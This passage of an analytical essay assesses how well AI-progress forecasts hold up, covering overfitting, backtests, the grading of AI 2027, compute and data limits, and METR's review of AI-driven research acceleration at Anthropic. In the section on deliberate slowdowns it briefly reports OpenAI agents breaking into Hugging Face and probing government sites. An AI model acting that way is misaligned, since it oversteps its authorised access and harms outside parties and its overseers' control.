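Economists and meteorologists have faced the same problem with much longer records, and American inflation forecasts are a cautionary example. In the 1970s, professional forecasters tended to predict too little inflation, largely because two sharp rises in oil prices surprised them. An economist reviewing that decade would have found a clear bias over dozens of quarterly surveys and might have decided to raise every new forecast to compensate.

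Inflation then fell from 13.5% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, and many forecasters, after a decade of underestimating it, now overestimated it. Adding the shortfall from the 1970s would have made their forecasts worse. If a forecaster predicted 6% and the outcome was 4%, adding a two-point offset learned from the earlier decade would have doubled the error from two points to four. Both difficulties with AI forecasts appear here. The dozens of surveys contained only a few independent surprises, and the forecasters had begun to correct themselves by the time the offset could have been estimated.

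Weather services, by contrast, successfully subtract past errors every day. A computer model of the atmosphere divides the world into grid cells that are too coarse to represent every valley and coastline. A method called Model Output Statistics compares years of the model's forecasts with measurements from each weather station and fits an equation that turns the model's output into a local forecast. The equation is much like Mincer and Zarnowitz's line, but with several variables instead of one. If the model is usually two degrees too warm in a certain valley on clear winter nights, the equation subtracts two degrees under those conditions.

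The method works because the errors repeat. Cold air collects in the valley every winter for the same physical reason, and the model makes the same error each time. Each station also adds a new comparison of forecast and observation every day, and even a few seasons contain many separate weather systems. Meteorologists can therefore distinguish a lasting bias from a run of odd weather far sooner than anyone can identify a lasting bias in annual AI forecasts.

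An upgrade to the weather model can remove that advantage immediately. Suppose a new version has a finer grid, represents the valley properly and no longer runs two degrees too warm. The old equation would still subtract two degrees and make an accurate forecast too cold, which is double correction again. Meteorologists therefore re-estimate their equations after a substantial upgrade. To avoid waiting years for new data, they can run the new version on past dates and compare its forecasts with the recorded weather.

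Human forecasters can't do this. Once a forecaster changes how he reads trends, as Todd did, or a panel replaces some of its members, the old record comes from a method no longer in use. Asking them to forecast 2022 again would be pointless because they know what happened, so measuring their new bias means waiting for new forecasts to come due.

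## Whether repaired models predict better or only explain the past

By the end of 2025, it was easy to explain why AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected. Companies had adopted reasoning training, and a forecasting model that includes a term for it fits the scores of 2024 and 2025 well. But anyone adding that term in 2025 already knew how large it had to be, so the fit doesn't show that the model would have predicted the acceleration or will predict the next change.

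This is the main objection to repair, and answering it takes an out-of-sample test, which checks a method against outcomes that nobody used to build it. Such tests are scarce. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes and too little independent checking of its most influential models. (Language models drafted most of that report, which the research organisation RAND published after its staff had revised it and checked the facts.)

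### Choosing the cause afterwards

Even the explanation from reasoning training is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and uses a program to estimate when progress changed speed. The estimated date is April 2024, when the pace nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out that September, so if the April date is right, reasoning training may have kept the acceleration going but can't have started it.

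The April date may also be wrong. When Ho and colleagues ran their program on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they measure, so the jump in both Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon could come from a shared flaw.

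A forecaster can therefore attribute the same numbers to reasoning training, to some earlier improvement or to the way people build benchmarks. These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027, and the scores from 2024 and 2025 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Two models with the same past

Statisticians use the word overfitting for a model that treats accidents in its data as if they would happen again. In this invented example, the time horizon really grows by two doublings a year, but the measurements for 2023 and 2024 are off by 0.2. One forecaster draws the best straight line through four years of measurements. Another uses a curve with four adjustable coefficients. The numbers are doublings since 2022:

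| Year | Measurement | Straight line | Four-coefficient curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2026 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 2027 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 17.0 |

The curve fits the first four years perfectly because four coefficients can always fit four points. Two small measurement errors appear in it as an acceleration, and by 2027 its forecast is too high by seven doublings, or a factor of 128. Each cause a forecaster adds to a model requires at least one more coefficient, and there are only a few years of good AI data for estimating them.

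Perfect measurements wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose the time horizon has been growing by 1.71 doublings a year, and then grows by 3.00 in the year when companies adopt reasoning training. Reasoning training may have given a single boost of 1.29 doublings or permanently raised the pace, and both explanations fit the data exactly. If the time horizon is now eight hours, in three years it would be about 280 hours under the first explanation and about 4,100 under the second.

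Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a disagreement of this kind among forecasters in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They report that people looking at METR's measurements disagree strongly over the extent to which the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They looked for other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding.

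### Planned data centres

Defenders of repair can reply that some causes are visible before they have any effect. A large data centre takes many months to build, and its owner has to order chips and arrange for electricity before it opens. A forecaster can add up the announced projects and estimate next year's computing power before anyone has trained a model with it. Sarma and colleagues also think that trends in computing power and investment are useful for prediction, because trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware and investment reflects informed bets by people with money at stake.

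Forecasts of computing power have done fairly well. Cotra and Davidson roughly anticipated the boom in data centres, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that growth in computing power was mostly on schedule when they graded their own scenario in February 2026. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. They estimated that no leading company had completed one much bigger than the run behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were extremely unsure because companies disclose so little.

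That exception is a problem for models like Cotra's, which forecast the largest training run. A list of planned data centres shows how much computing power companies will have, but not how they will divide it among bigger training runs, reasoning training, experiments and customers. Computing power is also the easiest input to foresee, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say that most of their uncertainty about dates comes from how much capability a given amount of it produces.

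### Backtests

A backtest imitates a forecast by fitting a model to older or weaker AI systems and checking its predictions for newer or stronger ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted their formulas to the 47 of 77 openly available language models that had needed the least computation to train, and kept the other 30 for the test. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers. The first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that turned these numbers into a score on some other task.

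The curves predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, even on tasks like unscrambling words, where other researchers thought ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably. Predictions from training computation alone were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, with good results.

Publishing the formulas first protects well against hindsight. But the method needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so nobody can use it until the model exists. It shows that results on one set of tasks predict results on another, which is a different problem from predicting next year's models.

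Predicting a model's results on one set of questions from its results on another can also fail for the strongest models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways to estimate a model's full score from a tenth of a benchmark's questions. When the researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%, nearly all the sophisticated methods did worse than a plain average over randomly chosen questions. The same methods beat that average when the tested models resembled those used for fitting.

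The one exception was AIPW, a technique that makes a prediction with a statistical model and then corrects it by that model's average error on a random sample of questions. AIPW did best on unfamiliar AI models, and in effect it applies an offset without repairing the statistical model. It was clearly worse than its competitors on familiar AI models, where their detailed assumptions still held. The comparison with AI forecasting is loose because AIPW measures its error on the same AI model it is evaluating, while a forecaster has only errors from earlier years.

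To predict how future models will perform, a forecaster needs an input she can know or estimate ahead of time. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two such inputs, training compute and release date. They used each to predict benchmark scores, either directly or through a general measure of ability. The general measures were Elo, a rating based on people's choices between two models' answers, and PC-1, the main factor behind models' scores on a range of benchmarks.

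They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for the best models in each test period, in percentage points:

| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
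| By way of PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better overall than training computation, although a date doesn't cause anything. It stands in for chips, algorithms, data and whatever else improved over the same period, whereas training computation is only one of these causes. The result is evidence against a model with a single cause, but much weaker evidence against a repaired model with several.

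In a separate test on all the models, not only the best, training computation predicted scores with a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, so release date is a poor guide to an ordinary model's score. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who found that training computation predicted average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. A repaired forecasting model may therefore predict overall progress well and still fail on the specific ability that a capability threshold depends on.

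These errors are weak evidence about longer forecasts, because few models were the best of their time and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

Ho and colleagues tested a forecast over a full year. They fitted a straight line to the best models' capabilities up to September 2024 and extended it. The line slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, since every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The line did not account for reasoning training, yet it came fairly close in the period when reasoning training was supposed to have upset the forecasts.

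This is good evidence for simple trends over one year. However, by Ho and colleagues' conversion, a forecast 0.1 units too low on their scale would make the predicted time horizon about 31% too short. If the growth rate has changed, the error also grows every year.

### A missing cause that the forecasters knew about

Pimpale and colleagues went on to make real forecasts, which they published in February 2025. They had seen o1 by then, and they warned that their method left out the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer questions. They thought this might make their forecasts too low. The AI Digest survey asked people about the same three benchmarks at almost the same time, so the two sets of forecasts can go side by side:

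| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasters were right to worry about Cybench and RE-Bench. But their SWE-bench Verified forecast was six points too high, and repairing it by adding reasoning training would have made it worse. Knowing that a model omits a cause, and even the direction of that cause's effect, isn't enough to fix a particular forecast if something else has the opposite effect.

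The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair to them because their forecast assumed agents with simple tools and instructions, and they expected agents with better ones to score higher. On the other two benchmarks, a formula that used only release dates and Elo ratings did about as well as the survey's median forecaster, who could take any cause into account.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known detailed forecast of how causes will combine to speed up AI. It describes AI companies using their own systems to accelerate AI research, which takes them from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contained many numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade it in February 2026.

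They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality was on schedule and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. They grouped the predictions into categories, such as computing power, and combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on how they combined the categories, and they summarised it as about 65%. After more data came in, a preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

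Weighting all the predictions equally, without categories, gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84% on the February data. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse measure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they cared more about what AI could do. That is reasonable, but the choice of measure matters as much as the later data did. An event that the scenario put 24 months after publication would come at 37 months at a pace of 65%, 32 months at 75% and 29 months at 84%.

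The individual grades depended on even finer choices. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high, with the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5%. For the time horizon at 80% success, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the path that the team's model implied, but 0.66 times when measured against the path in their published graph, which contained a mistake.

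They also had to adjust for METR's new version of the time horizon. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured both ways and found that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, even if AI had improved at the same speed. With only seven systems, the true value of the 1.2 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

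Another low grade came from a wrong starting value. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet released a study in which AI tools made programmers slower. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Compared with that original estimate, the speedup had barely changed, even though the team believed it had grown significantly over the year.

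The scenario was too fast overall. Adding an upward offset from the 2022 tournament would have increased its error, so a forecaster who considers many accelerating causes can have the opposite bias from one who ignores them. But the writers said that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were later. They therefore already expected reality to be slower than the scenario more often than not, which explains some of the gap.

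After grading the scenario, they used both corrections. They first slowed the rest of the scenario to 65% of its pace, which is an offset. This put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then used a model to account for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another detailed argument for artificial general intelligence by 2027, has been graded more roughly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* counts three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. Only four of these eight predictions have verdicts, so one grader's choice of predictions could easily change the result. The grader did write down what evidence would reverse each verdict,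 which makes it harder to explain away a miss afterwards.

### A repaired model three months later

The *AI 2027* team has also built a formal model, the AI Futures Model, which it updates every few months. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed several of the model's inputs. It shortened the estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years of human work to one, and his median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

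The new doubling time came largely from new measurements, but Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Nobody can check the judgement until AI automates coding, and he could change it before then whenever a new model impresses or disappoints him.

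Soon after another update in August, the model faced an out-of-sample test. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

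If METR is right, the model was badly wrong about AI's contribution to AI research, the effect it was built to forecast. But nobody observed the 1.7 directly. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the miss would be much smaller.

The aftermath fits the objection about hindsight quite well. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, involving different inputs and structures, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They also tried several ways of forecasting when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. The runs of their model that matched the 1.7 had a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of these methods used recent evidence, but their dates span more than a year.

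In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi argued that forecasters who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. If he is right, the information they needed to repair their models was available before their forecasts missed, but they didn't trust it enough to use it. They had reason to be cautious, since AI companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly.

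### Errors in the inputs

With a repaired model, a forecaster has to make several forecasts instead of one. To predict capability in 2028 from effective compute, she has to predict that year's spending, chip prices, training run lengths and algorithmic progress. She may know more about these than about capability itself, but any of her predictions can be wrong.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still very uncertain, although misjudging it was the largest single error in Biological Anchors and researchers have studied it closely since. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability extra computation adds within three families of Meta's Llama models, then attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. Across the three families, the plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor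 of 50.

If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, as in the arithmetic on Cotra's forecast, effective compute takes 22 years to increase a trillionfold with no algorithmic progress, 9 years with sixfold progress a year and 5 years with fiftyfold. Counting from 2020, the increase would be complete in 2042, 2029 or 2025. The 2025 date has already proved wrong, but the other two are still 13 years apart, and they differ only in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

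Errors in the inputs multiply, which makes them easier to handle as logarithms, where they add. Suppose each of four yearly growth rates has a typical error of 0.10, or roughly 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the product is

√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.20

If the errors in the rates all go in the same direction, the total error is 0.40. After five years at the wrong rates, the forecast is off by a factor of about 2.7 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

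If extending the past trend in effective compute has a typical error of 0.20 a year, a four-input model with independent errors predicts better than the trend only if each input is more than twice as precise as the trend. If the errors are perfectly correlated, each input has to be more than four times as precise. Both thresholds also assume that the formula connecting the inputs is exactly right.

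In AI forecasts, some errors are probably correlated. An unforeseen investment boom will raise spending on chips and also pay for more researchers, who improve the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's post-mortem describes a similar pattern in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, whose smaller errors happened to be in the same direction as the large one.

### Against a trend line

A repaired model takes more work than a trend line and can go wrong in more ways, so it should at least predict better. The 2022 tournament offers one comparison of careful human reasoning with such simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the participants' median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

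The forecasters spent months discussing causes and writing out their reasons, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve on a trend by reasoning. It is less relevant to AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit a simple rule. On MATH, a line through the earlier scores would also have missed the 2022 jump.

A forecaster who extends a trend also has to decide which years to include. The best models on Ho and colleagues' scale improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Over three years, the faster rate adds about one more unit than the slower one, which by their conversion makes the time horizon roughly 40 times longer. To choose between the rates, the forecaster has to judge whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 will last, and she can't determine that from the trend line.

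## Whether AI progress will slow or speed up

AI progress has depended on inputs that multiply every year, which can't continue forever. A company that spends $50 billion on computing power this year and triples that amount annually will be spending about $4 trillion a year four years from now, more than a tenth of what the American economy produces annually. Forecasters disagree about when growth in spending will slow, how much AI progress would slow with it, and whether AI systems that help with research could offset the slowdown.

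### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI tried to work out how large a training run could be by 2030. Its study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, started from the trend at the time, a fourfold increase each year, which led to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. These were its central estimates of the largest run that each limit would allow:

| Limit | Operations | Compared with the trend |
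|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | about the same |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 4.5 times as large |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 10 times as large |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 150 times as large |

The ranges around these figures were wide, but Epoch concluded that growth could probably continue to the end of the decade and that electricity was the tightest limit.

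Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 27 megawatts of power. A run 5,000 times as large would take 135 gigawatts on the same chips and schedule. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut that fourfold, a less precise number format to halve it, and a longer run to cut it to a third. Together, these savings would bring it down to about 6 gigawatts, the output of roughly six nuclear reactors. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a developer that can't get enough electricity in one place has to generate its own or split the run between sites.

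Chip production can stall for lack of a single input. Each AI processor needs fast memory beside it and a specialised packaging process to join the two, and only a few companies can supply either. Reasoning models need even more memory because they have to store intermediate results until they finish an answer. Developers also need chips to serve their customers, which leaves fewer for training new models.

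Developers' need for text grows more slowly than their need for computing power. DeepMind researchers published a rule of thumb in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Under this rule, four times as much computation requires twice as much text. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens, but Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion. Developers can fill some of the gap with pictures, video and AI-written text, but unchecked AI-written text may pass one model's mistakes on to the next.

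Reasoning training depends more on tasks than on text. The model tries a task several times and learns from the difference between its successes and its failures, so it learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. In a simple version of the method, a task's usefulness is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate. This product is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time. As models improve, developers have to keep finding harder tasks and reliable ways to check the answers.

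Money can eventually relieve most of these shortages, as long as investors believe that customers will pay. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, but their spending could keep multiplying only if their revenue did too. Delays are harder to reduce with money. Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that growth in computing power would slow because bigger projects take longer to complete.

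None of these limits looked close at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, and other companies may face tighter limits.

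### From slower computing to slower progress

If computing power does start to grow more slowly, a forecaster needs a rule for how much AI progress will slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived one for the time horizon. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Their equation for algorithms is

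d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing power that goes into experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This can stay constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's computing power, then

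growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%.

Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which means the time horizon doubles 0.89 times for each doubling of computing power. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if computing power grows fourfold a year, and about every 14 months if it grows twofold.

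To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope between training compute and time horizon (on logarithmic scales) explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how well the developers had balanced model size against data. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

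The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. This moves the forecast date for an AI system with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task from 2029 to 2033. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

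The delay is longer for harder thresholds because more of the growth happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles twice a year for two years, then once a year. A threshold four doublings away still arrives on time, after two years. A threshold eight doublings away takes six years instead of four, and one twelve doublings away takes ten instead of six. If larger training runs also bring diminishing returns, and the levelling off is weak evidence that they do, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon.

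The most debatable assumption is that computing power is the only thing limiting research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more chips. In an appendix they add research labour to the equation, giving it 67% of the weight and experimental compute 33%. They did this to allow for human staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, but the same formula shows what AI labour could do:

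| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in research labour | Growth of the time horizon, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.6-fold | 100% |
| Twofold | 1.6-fold | 57% |
| Fourfold | Tenfold | 155% |
| Twofold | Tenfold | 112% |

If AI systems increased the effective amount of research labour tenfold every year, they would more than make up for a halving of the growth in computing power. After a single tenfold increase, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

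Recent data don't fit the compute-only version of the model well. In that version, computing power would have to grow about tenfold a year for the time horizon to double every four months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. This makes forecasting from compute alone risky, though it doesn't refute the model, because experimental compute may have grown faster and Anthropic is only one company.

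### Repeating the gain from reasoning training

Progress could slow even if computing power keeps growing, because part of the recent gain came from expanding reasoning training while it was still cheap. Take a training run with 99 units of pretraining and 1 unit of reasoning training. Each tenfold increase in reasoning training might bring a similar improvement, but the cost rises steeply:

| Units of reasoning training | Units in the whole run | Increase over the previous run |
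|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 199 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 452% |

Josh You argued in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) that the growth of reasoning training might soon slow. The compute used for it was then growing about tenfold every few months, and he thought it could catch up with the rest of training within a year or so. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, or about fourfold a year. Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reasoning training also uses compute inefficiently. He estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the improvement from 100 times as much compute per answer would require 10,000 times as much reasoning training.

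The resulting slowdown might be mild. In the invented formula given earlier for the time horizon, if reasoning training grows fourfold a year instead of tenfold, the horizon doubles 2.69 times a year instead of 3.01, or about every 4.5 months instead of every 4. The slowdown would be more serious if developers also stopped increasing the computation used for each answer.

Developers may also find ways to get more out of the same amount of reasoning training, as they have for pretraining by improving algorithms. Results from 2026 show little sign that the gains have run out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found acceleration in three of its four measures, and this was still visible in April, about a year after You's article. But companies don't publish how they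 divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reasoning training has already caught up.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers can also slow down on purpose, and a forecast based on chips and electricity will miss this. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

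That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Short pauses make little difference to a forecast. If the time horizon normally doubles every four months, a two-week pause in growth leaves it about 8% shorter than it would have been, while a six-month pause leaves it shorter by a factor of 2.8. The actual effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving their algorithms while a training run is on hold. If only one company pauses, its competitors can set the next records, and the trend for the best systems may hardly change.

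A long industry-wide pause would matter much more, and it would also make forecasts harder to grade. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their November 2026 update. If companies or governments agree to one and the predicted AI arrives late, the delay won't show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

When Amodei made his appeal, METR was already inside Anthropic measuring how fast the company was moving. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and they held around fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The best-known number from the investigation is that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, but the figures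 that people quote from it and build on it rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement on Anthropic's internal index |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measurement |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Measurement |
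| Overall progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | METR's judgement |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | METR's guess |
| Pace of progress due to AI | 1.7 times the historical rate | Calculation by Lifland and colleagues |

The 1.9 is open to doubt because the figure for all developers is 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or the rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Ord also reached 1.4, but in a different way. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the acceleration in scores is much smaller.

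Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to check the comparison between companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

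Shlegeris's reply would be stronger if other people could see the evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

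### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 80% is less certain than the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and extra money can also pay for experiments, data and staff.

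Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its wording, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

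A figure near 12 is at least the right order of magnitude. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Better algorithms provide only a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is 3 times if *s* is one-half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for other causes of the acceleration.

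Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Her estimate's agreement with the staff's 12 is only mild support, because other plausible assumptions would give quite different answers.

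These estimates matter because Anthropic has set a capability threshold that is met if progress reaches twice its earlier pace and AI plausibly caused the acceleration. The company's August report said the pace had less than doubled, but according to Rodriguez, METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and a later version said it had. A measurement of this kind, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, could not have settled whether the company was just above or just below two.

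### Extending the acceleration

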